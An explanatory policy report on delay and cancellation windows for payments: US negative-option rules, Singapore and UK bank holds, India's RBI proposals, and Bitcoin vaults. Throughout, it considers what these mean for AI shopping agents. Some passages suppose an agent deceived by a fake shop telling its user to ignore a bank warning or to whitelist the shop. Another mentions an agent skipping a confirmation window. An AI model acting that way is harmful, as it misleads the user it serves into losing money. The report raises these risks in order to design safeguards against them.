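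### Who should send the notice

Sellers who profit from silence have a reason to make the notice easy to miss, and they can comply with the law and still give it a dull subject line. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, points out that subscribers who have to reconfirm every month will sometimes forget and sometimes reconsider, and the seller loses revenue either way. If a service had 100,000 subscribers at $15 a month and a clearer reminder led 5% of them to cancel, it would lose $75,000 a month.

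In January 2026, the FTC accused JustAnswer, a website that connects people with experts, of advertising access for $1 to $5 while charging up to $125 a month. According to the complaint, the subscription fee appeared in smaller type between the card fields and the confirmation button. A US Senate investigation that began in 2009 looked at three companies that enrolled online shoppers in membership clubs using card numbers passed on by other retailers. According to Rijo, the practice brought in over $1 billion, and there were 1.4 million chargeback requests between 2006 and 2008.

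Card networks have tried to limit this conflict of interest. Since April 2020, Visa has required sellers to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a free trial, while Mastercard requires notice three to seven days ahead. Visa also requires sellers to label that charge as a converted trial on the customer's bank statement. The seller still writes the email. A customer who misses it can find the label on her statement, but only after she has paid.

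India's arrangement is better for the customer because her bank or card issuer sends the notice before the payment. Banks also earn fees on card purchases, but they have much less to lose from one cancelled order than the shop does. The company that runs a shopping agent could share the shop's incentive to avoid cancellations if it earns a commission on each sale. That is another reason, besides the risk of an agent hiding the notice, to have the buyer's bank send it.

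### The unfinished American rule

In 2024, the FTC amended its rules to cover every kind of negative option, including automatic renewals and free trials, and to require sellers to obtain express consent and offer a simple way to cancel. On 8 July 2025, six days before the final compliance date, a federal appeals court struck down the amended regulation because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of its economic effects. In February 2026, the FTC restored the old book-club text to the federal code.

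A month later, the FTC restarted rulemaking with an advance notice, the earliest formal stage, and took comments until 13 April. The law firm Covington expected this to lead to a broader rule (*FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule*, 2026). But Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the notice has no draft text and that the FTC is asking whether a new rule is necessary at all. The agency could still decide not to issue one. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Leaving New York, Never Easy, But Now A Little Easier* (2026), written after a New York City rule took effect on 1 October, describes the federal effort as still in its early stages.

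The FTC says it received more than 90 complaints a day about negative options in 2025, up from at least 33 in late 2020. Growth in subscriptions could explain part of that increase. But the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau says negative option subscriptions can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026).

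The 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act still applies to online negative options. It requires sellers to disclose the terms before they take billing details, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. It is less clear how the act would apply to a shopping agent. If the buyer's own software waits two hours and then places an order, the shop receives an ordinary purchase and doesn't interpret anyone's silence, so the FTC's definition of a negative option may not fit. A shop that runs the window itself comes closer to meeting that definition.

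A business that breaks New York City's rule is liable for subscription charges after the customer's first attempt to cancel, even if that attempt failed. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner therefore advises businesses to keep records of attempted cancellations as well as completed ones. An agent's operator could do the same, so that a buyer whose cancellation failed with an error message would have proof that she had tried in time.

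## Bank holds on suspicious transfers in Singapore and the United Kingdom

Banks in Singapore and the United Kingdom can delay a transfer when they suspect fraud. Singapore's largest banks may hold a transfer for 24 hours and then send it unless the customer cancels, which makes the hold a delay-and-cancel window. British banks may take up to three extra business days to investigate, and they don't treat the customer's silence as approval. These transfers are usually much larger than a shopping agent's orders. The banks also have to deal with criminals trying to get the payment through, a problem that book clubs and Auto Buy mostly don't face.

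### Singapore's 24-hour hold

The Singapore rule took effect on 15 October 2025 and covers personal current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000 (about US$38,700) at seven large retail banks. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the bank rejects a digital transfer or holds it for 24 hours if the transfer, added to withdrawals over the previous 24 hours, would take out more than half the balance. It does the same to every later transfer from the account.

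Suppose a woman has S$80,000 in savings. At 9 a.m. she sends S$30,000 to a builder, and the payment goes through. At 3 p.m. she sends S$15,000 for a used car, bringing the day's total to S$45,000, or 56% of her starting balance. Her bank holds the S$15,000 and tells her in its app how to cancel. If she does nothing, the bank sends the car payment at 3 p.m. the next day. If she sends a friend S$50 for dinner that evening, the bank holds that too.

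If her bank had rejected the S$15,000 transfer, no money would have left her account until she verified the payment with the bank and sent it again. The rule therefore lets each bank decide whether a suspicious transfer goes through when the customer does not respond.

The rule counts all withdrawals over 24 hours, so it is harder to evade than India's limit on recurring payments, which applies to each payment separately. Splitting S$45,000 into three transfers of S$15,000 doesn't avoid the rule, because the third transfer still takes the total over the threshold.

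The association describes the hold as a "cognitive break" for victims who made the transfer themselves. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* says that in 81.8% of the scams reported that year, victims made the transfer themselves after a scammer manipulated them.

The rule is also part of a wider framework against phishing, in which the customer may not know about the transfer at all. OCBC, one of the seven banks, describes on its customer page *Shared Responsibility Framework* how a scammer poses as a real business, gets the customer to type her login details into a fake website, and uses them to take over her account. She would cancel the transfer at once if she saw the notice. But according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), banks send the notice through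 the same channel the transfer came from. If the scammer is using her internet banking, the notice may appear on the scammer's screen. OCBC also sends customers real-time alerts about outgoing payments, which gives her another chance to find out.

### Easy to cancel, harder to speed up

OCBC customers can cancel a held transfer in the bank's app, but to release it early they must use their card and PIN at one of the bank's cash machines. Other banks may verify urgent payments at a branch or by phone. The extra step inconveniences genuine customers, but a thief who has only a customer's online password can't complete it.

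The same asymmetry would suit a shopping agent. Anyone watching the order, including another program, could cancel it. Ending the wait early with a "buy now" button would require something the agent doesn't have, such as the user's fingerprint. Otherwise, an agent that had misread a web page could skip the window meant to catch its mistake.

Customers can't opt out of the Singapore rule or approve a recipient in advance. The exemptions include recurring standing instructions, direct debits through the local GIRO system, and payments to organisations the bank recognises as billers. The rule also doesn't affect cash withdrawals at branches and ATMs.

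Transfers to a customer's own account at another bank can also be held. Fintech News Singapore reported on letters to The Straits Times, one questioning the hold on such transfers and another urging banks not to slow down genuine payments. The association and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, replied that banks can't confirm who owns an account at another bank, and that scammers have moved money through victims' own accounts before dispersing it.

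Banks pay interest on the money while they hold it. For other costs, such as late fees or a missed share purchase, the association advises customers to plan ahead. Planning ahead is reasonable for a house deposit, but it doesn't help someone who needs to pay a hospital on a Sunday night and can't reach the bank.

### Staying under half

A fixed threshold also lets people see how to avoid it. In CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*, Kelvin Law of Nanyang Business School predicts that customers will transfer just under half, say 49%. He also suggests that people who want flexibility keep a second account with less than S$50,000.

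A scammer could give a victim the same advice. A victim with S$80,000 in an account could send S$39,000 on Monday without triggering a hold. That would leave S$41,000, which is below the S$50,000 minimum, so under the published terms the rule would not cover a second transfer on Wednesday. The bank's other fraud checks might still catch it.

Law also points out that the rule protects people with large balances less. Someone with S$1 million in an account could lose S$500,000 in a day before the hold applied. Because banks apply the threshold to each account separately, the rule doesn't protect someone with S$40,000 in each of three accounts. The association says a lower minimum could produce too many false alerts and inconvenience most customers. The experts CNA interviewed wanted more data before judging whether S$50,000, 50% and 24 hours are the right numbers.

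### Britain's time to investigate

In the United Kingdom, banks must normally complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, although most Faster Payments take seconds. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, which took effect on 30 October 2024, let a bank take up to 72 hours longer, counting only business days, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

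The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out how the regulator expects banks to use this time. Suppose a man orders a £12,000 transfer to an investment firm on a Thursday afternoon. By the end of Friday, his bank must have established its grounds for suspicion and told him about the delay, the reason for it, and any information it needs from him. It can then hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday. But if it speaks to him on Monday and establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must make the payment then.

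The FCA says an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious. A bank needs facts that point to fraud, though it doesn't need to know that fraud has occurred. In Singapore, the amounts alone trigger a hold on the woman's car payment, even if the seller is her brother. Customers can predict when the Singapore rule will apply, but the British test should delay fewer genuine payments if banks apply it well.

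| | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than half the balance leaves within 24 hours | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer |
| Longest delay | 24 hours | End of the fourth business day after the order |
| Main purpose | The customer can reconsider | The bank can investigate |
| If the customer doesn't respond to a hold | The bank sends the money | The bank decides whether to pay or refuse |
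| Ending the delay early | The customer verifies the payment | The bank pays once its enquiries clear the payment |

During a delay, a British bank can contact the payer, the police or the recipient's bank. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they are still suspicious after four days but have found nothing new. The FCA answered that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment, so the extra time helps only if the bank learns something during it.

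### Who pays for the delay

A British bank that delays a payment must cover any resulting interest and charges, whether or not the payment goes ahead. If the delay makes a customer late with a credit card bill, the bank owes her the late fee. It doesn't owe her for wider losses, such as the profit on an investment she couldn't make in time.

In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), Alex Reddish of the payments company Tribe Payments warned that delaying payments could damage customers' credit records and leave businesses short of cash. Others in the industry feared that banks would use the rules to delay payments to newer financial firms. John Burns, a former regulator, replied that sending money to such a firm isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion.

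The power doesn't cover card payments that the shop initiates, so it would miss many of an agent's purchases. It covers bank transfers that an agent starts through a payment initiation service, a company that the customer authorises to send payments from her account. Firms told the FCA that if the bank delays one of these transfers, the shop may assume that the customer has cancelled and withhold the goods, then receive the payment days later.

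The FCA didn't require banks to tell the payment service about a delay, and the service can't cancel the order. An agent that hears nothing from the shop might buy the same pump elsewhere, and its user could pay twice. As with the unanswered hotel payment described earlier, the agent should treat the payment as pending until the bank confirms that it has failed.

### The forecast and the missing data

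Before the British power took effect, the Treasury estimated its value in an impact assessment. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent panel that checks such estimates, found the first version not fit for purpose. The committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the Treasury had quantified almost none of the costs to banks, had ignored business customers, and had made a spreadsheet error. The estimated number of payments that would generate a potential fraud alert was 16 million to 27 million in the first version and 2.7 million to 16.4 million, or 0.04% to 0.24% of all payments, after correction.

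The correction explains most of the drop in the estimated annual benefit to business, from £33.1 million to £9.3 million. The revised assessment estimated a total net benefit of £87.7 million. Banks and other payment firms would gain £86.3 million of this because they would have fewer victims to reimburse. Customers would save the other £1.4 million in excess charges, which banks can deduct from a refund, up to £100.

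The committee accepted the revised version but still rated its monitoring plan "weak". It also wanted the Treasury to explain its assumptions about how many alerts would be for real scams and how many would be false alarms. That split gives the flag precision, which is the share of flagged payments that the payer doesn't want, or wouldn't want if she knew the truth.

A rough comparison suggests that most alerts would be false. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluated Britain's policies on authorised push payment fraud, counted about 35,000 scam transactions a month over Faster Payments, or 420,000 a year. The Treasury's lowest estimate is 2.7 million alerts. If that total is annual, fewer than one alert in six would involve a completed scam, even if every scam triggered an alert. The share of alerts involving scams could be higher, since this count leaves out scams that banks stopped.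 But an alert only starts the bank's enquiries, and banks may clear most flagged payments without delaying them.

The FCA expects firms to record the reason for each delay, its length, the value of the payment, and whether the bank completed or refused it. In 2024 it planned to collect this information through its ordinary supervision at first and later consult on a permanent system. It doesn't appear to have published any figures on how often banks use the power. The records it described would make it possible to distinguish a bank that refuses 300 of every 1,000 payments it delays from one that refuses three.

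Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of APP scams was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower after October 2024 than in 2023. But the evaluation didn't test the delay power, which Frontier's July 2026 webinar slides, *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026), list as out of scope.

The evaluation instead attributes the fall at least partly to mandatory reimbursement, which took effect on 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the power to delay. Banks must now refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Fraud fell most at the firms that had the most of it, as expected if the new liability gave them a reason to act. Delays may have helped at some firms, but the evaluation provides no evidence that the power to delay caused any part of the 21% fall.

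Even the link to reimbursement is uncertain. The rules applied to every firm at about the same time, so the evaluators could not compare firms under the rules with firms outside them. The data also covers only the first year, before many victims of long-running scams had reported them. The trade body UK Finance says the evaluation therefore undercounts romance and investment scams in particular.

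The evaluation offers some evidence on inconvenience. Banks told the consultants that they had introduced more checks, freezes and payment delays, but according to Frontier Economics' technical report, they supplied no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it held more payments at first but later held fewer legitimate ones. The ombudsman that handles complaints against financial firms reported relatively few about delays. This is mildly reassuring, although many people won't formally complain about a payment that arrives two days late.

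### Singapore's losses in 2026

Scam losses in Singapore also fell after the 24-hour hold took effect. Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026) reports police figures showing losses of S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from S$500.2 million a year earlier. Scam cases fell 14.4% to 16,821.

The comparison with 2025 may overstate the fall in losses, because the 2026 total could later be revised upward, as the 2025 total was. The police first reported losses of S$456.4 million for the first half of 2025, but now put them at S$500.2 million. Comparing the first published figures for both years gives a fall of 10%.

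The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) adds that cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%. A rule about draining large accounts should matter most in these cases, so the drop is consistent with the hold having helped. But the police credit a range of measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation scams. Losses were also falling before the hold existed, by 12.6% in the first half of 2025, when the number of cases fell by 26%.

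The police, MAS and the banks do not appear to have published how many transfers banks held, how many customers cancelled, or how many of the released transfers turned out to be scams. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether the hold stops a lot of fraud or mainly delays legitimate payments such as house deposits.

The evidence for contacting victims directly is better. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026), police and banks sent more than 32,800 text alerts to over 26,000 victims that year, urging them to stop sending money. Police also stopped 1,266 people whom financial institutions had referred because of suspicious attempted transfers. The police estimate that these and other interventions averted at least S$348 million in losses. That total includes more than S$72.2 million from the work with community police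 officers, or about S$57,000 for each of the 1,266 people.

The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre and Five Banks Collaborate to Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) describes a further joint operation in May and June 2026 that alerted more than 3,300 customers and averted over S$38 million in losses. All these totals of averted losses depend on an estimate of how much victims would otherwise have sent. They also measure the effect of warning customers by text, which can happen whether or not a bank is holding their money.

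### Victims who expect the hold

A scammer can prepare a victim for the delay. For example, a caller claiming to be a police officer might tell a man with S$90,000 in his account that criminals have access to it and that he must move S$60,000 to a "safe" one. The caller adds that the bank will routinely hold the transfer for 24 hours, and that he mustn't discuss the secret investigation with bank staff. The bank's notice then matches what the caller said, so the man doesn't cancel the transfer, and the money goes out the next day.

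The automatic release helps the scammer here because the victim doesn't have to do anything. If the bank had rejected the transfer, the victim would have had to verify it first, possibly by speaking to someone at the bank. OCBC's early release at a cash machine is also weaker against this fraud than against a stolen password, because the victim has his own card and PIN and the scammer can tell him to use them.

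A day's delay is more likely to help when the scam depends on urgency. Stomp's *‘They said I had to appear in court’* quotes Naveen Gondhi, a finance professor at INSEAD, who says scammers exploit fast, intuitive thinking and people should slow down and ask whether the situation makes sense. A man who panics about a court summons at noon may have doubts by evening, but someone who has spent four months talking to a supposed fiancé probably won't change her mind overnight. UK Finance says victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened.

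Other people can use the time a hold provides even if the victim doesn't. Law told CNA that the hold gives the customer, the bank and the police time to find out whether something is wrong. A British bank can ring the customer, check with the recipient's bank, and explain why it suspects fraud. Firms told the FCA that refusing the payment could send a trusting victim to another bank to try again, so they wanted to use the delay to talk the customer out of paying. The FCA confirmed that its rules allow this.

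Persuading customers that they are being scammed is expensive and doesn't always work. Firms told Frontier Economics that it can take several calls with experienced staff, sometimes lasting hours, and that some customers still refuse to believe them. One large bank spent £3.6 million on more and better-paid fraud staff, alongside new detection software. It said that by 2025 it was detecting 53% of scam payments by value before completion, up 43% since 2021. The bank reported these figures itself and didn't separate the effect of the staff from that of the software.

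If persuasion fails, someone may need the authority to overrule the customer. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police block the transactions of someone about to pay a scammer. Fintech News Singapore reported that police had issued two such orders by 21 August that year. This protects people who won't listen, but it takes away their control over their own money, which is a heavy restriction for ordinary purchases.

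Relatives have a harder time stepping in because the bank's notice goes to the customer. A daughter can help only if her father mentions the transfer, and the scammer may have told him not to. For agent purchases above a set amount, a user could name a relative to receive the same notice. Letting that relative cancel the purchase would protect the user more than a notice alone, though it could lead to family arguments about a legitimate purchase.

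A shopping agent could unintentionally help a scammer. If a fraudulent shop's website convinces the agent that the shop is genuine, the agent may tell its user that the bank's warning is routine and that she can ignore it. This is another reason to send the notice directly to the user and let only her answer it.

Banks are unlikely to investigate small orders this closely. In the technical report, one firm described its ability to prevent scams involving small, one-off payments as "almost non-existent", because so many alerts would risk overwhelming its staff or inconveniencing genuine customers. An employee might spend two hours on a £12,000 transfer, but not on a $180 pump. For most agent purchases, only the buyer and anyone she has asked to watch are likely to look at the order during a delay.

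## India's one-hour delay and why the 2026 draft dropped it

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, proposed a one-hour window for cancelling bank transfers. Seven months later it published draft rules that instead give a relative or friend an hour to approve a large transfer, which is blocked until they do. Both proposals target authorised push payment (APP) fraud, not shopping, and neither has taken effect, so there are no results to compare. But because the RBI proposed both with the same one-hour wait, they make it easier to see the effect of blocking a payment, rather than letting it through, when no one responds.

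### An hour to cancel

RBI's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, a discussion paper of 9 April 2026, proposed delaying transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more to another person's account. The bank would provisionally debit the sender's account and hold the money for an hour. The sender could cancel during that hour for any reason. Otherwise, the bank would send the money.

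If the transfer looked unusual, the bank could explain why and ask the customer to confirm it, and would send the money if he did. The RBI didn't say whether the bank should send or stop a suspicious transfer if he never replied.

The RBI also considered a delay at the recipient's bank, which would still work if a fraudster got past the delay at the payer's bank. It preferred to hold the money only at the payer's bank because that would be easier to implement.

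### Why one hour, and why ₹10,000

The RBI's main reason for the delay was that fraudsters pressure victims to act urgently so that they don't stop to think, and a forced pause could break that pressure. The RBI also cited the "golden hour" just after a fraudulent payment, when banks have the best chance of stopping the money before it disappears through other accounts. It gave no figures on how many victims recognise the fraud within an hour.

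A one-hour delay is probably too short to stop a "digital arrest", in which callers posing as officials persuade victims that they are under investigation. Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) says the callers may pressure a victim for hours or days. According to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), Indians filed more than 21,900 complaints about digital arrests between January and August 2026, involving over ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 per complaint.

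The evidence for the threshold is better. Transactions above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the rule could exclude more than half the cases and still cover nearly all the losses. If those shares held in 2025, when people reported 2.8 million frauds worth ₹229 billion, the average case above the threshold cost about ₹179,000 and the average case below it about ₹2,200.

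These figures don't show what share of flagged payments would be fraudulent, because they leave out the genuine transfers that banks would also hold. Business Today (2026) reports that UPI, the instant payment system, carried 133 billion payments in the first half of 2026. If one in a thousand had been a personal transfer above the threshold, banks would have held 133 million payments. At the 2025 rate, people report about 630,000 frauds above ₹10,000 every six months across all payment systems. Even if all of those had gone through UPI, only about one in 210 held payments would have been a reported fraud.

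Victims could also avoid the delay by splitting a payment, since the threshold applied to each transaction, not to a day's total as in Singapore. Seven transfers of about ₹8,600 would move ₹60,000 without a wait. Moneylife notes that the RBI is separately developing a fraud-detection platform that might spot such patterns.

### Talking the victim past the delay

The RBI wanted to let customers skip the one-hour delay for urgent payments. A payer could "whitelist" a single transaction so that it went through at once, or whitelist a payee so that no future payment to that account would be delayed.

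The RBI admitted that fraudsters could persuade victims to use this option. A caller who has convinced a man to send ₹60,000 to a "safe" account can also tell him to whitelist it first. According to Moneylife, fraudsters already get victims to add an account as a beneficiary in advance so that the later transfer looks normal.

A waiting period would make payee whitelisting safer. The same paper proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could change the trusted person on an account, but no wait before a whitelisting took effect. If a new payee had to wait a day, the man could still pay his landlord instantly, but the caller would have to keep him convinced overnight. A wait wouldn't work for whitelisting a single urgent payment, which must take effect immediately to be useful.

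A shopping agent fooled by a fraudulent shop might likewise advise its user to whitelist the shop. The software could show her how long the shop has existed and whether she has bought from it before, and delay the whitelisting until the next day.

The RBI listed other drawbacks. Banks would need new systems for queuing and cancelling transfers, and a delay conflicts with the purpose of instant payments. Customers might not understand why one payment waited an hour and another didn't.

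### The exemption for shops

The most important part of the proposal for agent purchases is that the hold would not have applied to merchant payments, whether by UPI, card or online banking. The RBI reasoned that banks and payment companies check merchants before letting them take payments, and that payment networks typically offer chargebacks. Transfers between people's accounts have no comparable safeguard.

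Suppose a woman asks her agent to spend at most ₹60,000 on a hotel in Jaipur for a cousin's wedding. The agent pays ₹58,000 for a non-refundable room at a genuine hotel 25 kilometres from the venue. She would have refused the room at a glance, but the agent stayed within its instructions.

The hotel would pass any check on merchants, and a chargeback would probably fail, as it would for the unwanted washing-machine pump. India's rules limiting customers' losses don't obviously help her either, because nobody has defrauded her. The changes that RBI (2026) announced on 24 June grew out of a proposal to extend those rules from unauthorised payments to other fraudulent ones. She can only ask the hotel to make an exception.

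The RBI's reasoning therefore applies to many frauds by fake shops, but not to an agent's poor choice. An hour's hold on the payment could have saved her ₹58,000 if she had read a notice that named the hotel and its location. But if she had wanted the room, the hold might have made her lose it.

A general delay on merchant payments would still be a bad idea. A customer at a till can't wait an hour, and an online buyer who has just chosen a fridge herself gains little from a pause. A narrower rule could cover only payments that an AI agent starts, but the bank would need a way to recognise them.

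The April proposal would have delayed some agent purchases anyway. If an agent bought a second-hand fridge from a private seller for ₹12,000 by bank transfer, the bank would have held the money, while a payment of the same amount to a shop would have gone straight through. This distinction makes sense for preventing fraud because the private seller has passed fewer checks, but an agent can choose the wrong fridge from either seller.

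In Business Standard's *Banks okay with RBI's payment delay proposal, seek easing of ₹10,000 cap*, a payments industry source raised a different worry about the exemption, asking what would happen if scammers moved to merchant payments. A criminal who registered as a merchant would avoid the delay.

### What the banks wanted

Most of the bankers quoted in the press accepted the delay but wanted a higher threshold. Those interviewed for NDTV Profit's *Bankers Oppose RBI's 1-Hour Lag On Online Transfers Over Rs 10,000* called the one-hour delay acceptable, despite the headline, and asked for a threshold of at least ₹25,000. One also wanted exemptions for tax payments and emergencies.

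The RBI's figures suggest that a higher threshold would still have covered most reported fraud by value. Transactions above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of that value, so a ₹25,000 threshold would have covered between about 92% and 98.5%. It would also have spared every genuine transfer between ₹10,000 and ₹25,000 from the delay. A senior private-sector banker told Business Standard that no scientific method could settle the threshold and that the RBI would have to try a figure and see how it worked.

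Cost was a bigger concern for the people who would have to build the system. Business Standard's *Bankers see merit in RBI's one-hour e-payment lag despite cost concerns* quotes a senior banker at a state-owned bank as saying that holding even a small fraction of UPI payments would require a different architecture and much more storage. He added that nobody makes money on UPI. An executive at a payments technology company said a delay was feasible, but engineers had tuned the existing systems to remove friction.

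Nearly all these people spoke anonymously, and they may not be representative. T Rabi Sankar, a former RBI deputy governor who agreed to be named, described the delay as an idea the bank had put out for comment and said, "If the feedback is negative, we will be happy to take it."

### The November draft

The draft the RBI issued on 23 November 2026 omits the delay, as Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*. It also omits a proposed ceiling on the yearly credits an account could receive without extra checks. According to MK's *RBI draft*, the RBI said it was acting on public feedback to the April paper. But neither article gives a reason for dropping the delay, and the RBI doesn't appear to have explained it elsewhere. The bankers' comments don't explain it either, since most of them asked for a different threshold.

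The RBI may not have abandoned the idea for good. Business Today reports that the bank's Payment Systems Report, released a week after the draft, still listed delayed credit among four potential safeguards. But the report's figures end in June, so that passage may just describe the April paper.

According to Business Standard's editorial, India's Supreme Court wants banks to identify transfers that don't fit a customer's past behaviour and temporarily suspend suspicious ones. That is closer to Britain's power to investigate than to an automatic one-hour delay for everyone.

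Instead of the delay, the draft would let customers name an adult as a "trusted person" who must approve transfers above an amount the customer sets. In April the RBI had proposed requiring this for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, with a right to opt out. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the November version is voluntary and open to everyone.

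Comments close on 14 December 2026. The RBI proposes to start the scheme on 1 July 2027, although banks could adopt it earlier, according to Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud*.

### The same ₹60,000 under both designs

Suppose the man has named his sister as his trusted person and set a limit of ₹50,000, the figure in ABP Live's *What Is RBI's Stop Switch Button*. At 3 p.m. he sends ₹60,000 through his bank's website, not UPI.

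| | April proposal | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the hour | The man | His sister |
| What that person can do | Cancel | Approve or reject |
| If that person does nothing | The bank sends the money at 4 p.m. | The bank rejects the transfer at 4 p.m. |
| What triggers the wait | The RBI's threshold of ₹10,000 | The man's own limit of ₹50,000 |
| Whether he can skip it | Yes, by whitelisting | Only by changing his settings, which takes 24 hours |

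If a scammer has deceived the customer, the one-hour delay proposed in April helps only if he changes his mind in that time. The November version brings in a trusted person, in this case his sister, who hasn't been talking to the scammer. The RBI gave this as a reason for involving a trusted person in April. Even if she misses the message, the money stays in his account.

The November design is worse if the payment is genuine. If the ₹60,000 is a deposit on a flat and his sister is on a plane, the bank rejects the transfer and he may lose the flat. Under the April design, the landlord would have had the money by 4 p.m.

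His sister may struggle to judge the transfer. She sees the amount, the recipient and any note, but not his balance. If he writes the note himself, a scammer could tell him to put "rent". She would do better to phone him, although he may lie if the scammer has told him to keep it secret. According to Republic World's *RBI Proposes ‘Stop Switch’ To Block All Outgoing Payments*, she would bear no financial liability. That makes volunteers easier to find, but it also means she loses no money if she approves carelessly.

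A scammer might try to replace the sister with an accomplice. The draft requires the bank to verify the new person's identity, notify both the customer and the sister, and wait 24 hours before making the change, so the sister would have a chance to object.

The second person matters less for an agent's purchase because the user, unlike a deceived payer, hasn't yet made the decision herself. Her own check would catch many of the agent's mistakes, though a relative could still help if a fake shop had fooled both her and the agent.

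### Payments the trusted person never sees

The November mechanism doesn't cover UPI, merchant payments or recurring payments. The UPI exclusion is new. The April delay would have covered personal transfers over UPI. Under the November mechanism, a scammer could ask the man to send the ₹60,000 by UPI, and his sister wouldn't hear about it.

How much this matters depends on whether one counts payments or money. UPI accounted for 86.7% of payment transactions in the first half of 2026 but only about 10% of their value, based on Business Today's totals. Large business transfers raise the value of non-UPI payments, so UPI's share of the money individuals send is probably higher.

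Because merchant payments are excluded, the trusted person would also never see the Jaipur booking. Like the April delay, the mechanism could apply to an agent's payment to a private seller if the agent used a bank transfer other than UPI and the amount was above the user's limit.

### The stop switch

The draft would also require banks to offer a "stop switch" (called a "kill switch" in the April paper), a single control that blocks all future payments a customer starts from an account. Unlike a cancellation window, it has no deadline and doesn't depend on a notice about a particular payment. It can't recall money that has already been sent.

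Turning the switch off requires authentication at least as strong as turning it on, and banks may add a waiting period. The aim, as at OCBC, is to make stopping easier than restarting.

The switch blocks new payment mandates but leaves ongoing recurring ones running, according to ETV Bharat's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Disable Debit Transactions, Protect Bank Customers* (2026). This gap could matter for agents because a shopping service that already had a recurring mandate could still charge the user after she pressed the switch. She would have to cancel the mandate separately.

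Other controls in the draft could limit an agent before it makes a mistake. Customers could cap each payment, the daily total to each beneficiary and the day's spending across all channels. They could also set hours when a payment channel is off. If a user blocked payments from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., an order an agent placed during those hours would fail, which would protect her as a blocking prompt does but without messaging her at night.

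The draft would also treat a bank as negligent if it failed to send a mandatory transaction alert and the customer disputed a fraudulent payment. This rule would take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the others. It would give banks a reason to send the alerts, but it wouldn't help the woman with the hotel in Jaipur, because her payment wasn't fraudulent.

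## Bitcoin vaults: delayed withdrawals with a recovery key

The Indian proposals rely on a bank that can hold and cancel a payment. Bitcoin has no bank to do this or to reverse a payment later, so a theft can be stopped only before the coins leave. Anyone who copies a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from a Bitcoin address, can empty that address within minutes. Wang's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* gives the example of the Coldcard hack of July 2026, in which attackers reconstructed private keys and drained more than 5,200 addresses.

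A vault is a way of storing bitcoin that delays every withdrawal. During the delay, the owner can send the coins to a safer address instead. Hacking Distributed's *how to implement secure bitcoin vaults* (2016) compares this to phoning the bank about a stolen credit card. If nobody intervenes, the withdrawal goes through, as an Auto Buy order does.

### Four transactions

Wang, a student researcher at MIT, describes a basic vault with four kinds of transaction. The owner deposits coins at the vault's address. To take them out, she signs a withdrawal request with her spending key. The request moves the coins into a waiting stage and starts a time-lock, a rule enforced by the blockchain that a transaction cannot complete before a set time has passed. When the lock expires, a withdrawal transaction pays the coins out. Until then, a recovery transaction can immediately send them to an address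 the owner chose when she set up the vault.

The delay starts when someone requests a withdrawal, not when the coins are deposited, so coins that have sat in a vault for five years are still subject to the full delay. The request also has to appear on the blockchain, where anyone can see it.

Anyone who can sign for an ordinary Bitcoin address can send its money anywhere. A vault must also restrict the destination. Developers call this kind of restriction a covenant, after the property-law clauses that limit how an owner may use land.

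### A stolen key and a 24-hour delay

Suppose a woman keeps 2 bitcoin in a vault that delays withdrawals by 144 blocks, or about 24 hours, since the network adds a block roughly every ten minutes. Her spending key is on her laptop, and the key to her recovery address is on paper in a safe-deposit box. A program on a computer at her brother's house monitors the blockchain for withdrawals.

Malware copies the spending key, and at 2:00 a.m. on Tuesday a thief requests a withdrawal of both coins to his own address. A block includes the request at 2:10, which starts the lock. The program finds no withdrawal on its list for that night, so it broadcasts the recovery transaction at 2:11. The next block includes it at 2:20. When the lock expires on Wednesday at about 2:10 a.m., the thief can't collect the coins because they have already moved.

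If the program could only send an alert and she read it at 7 a.m., she would still have 19 hours to recover the coins herself. If nobody were watching, the vault would only delay the theft until Wednesday, when the thief would get both coins.

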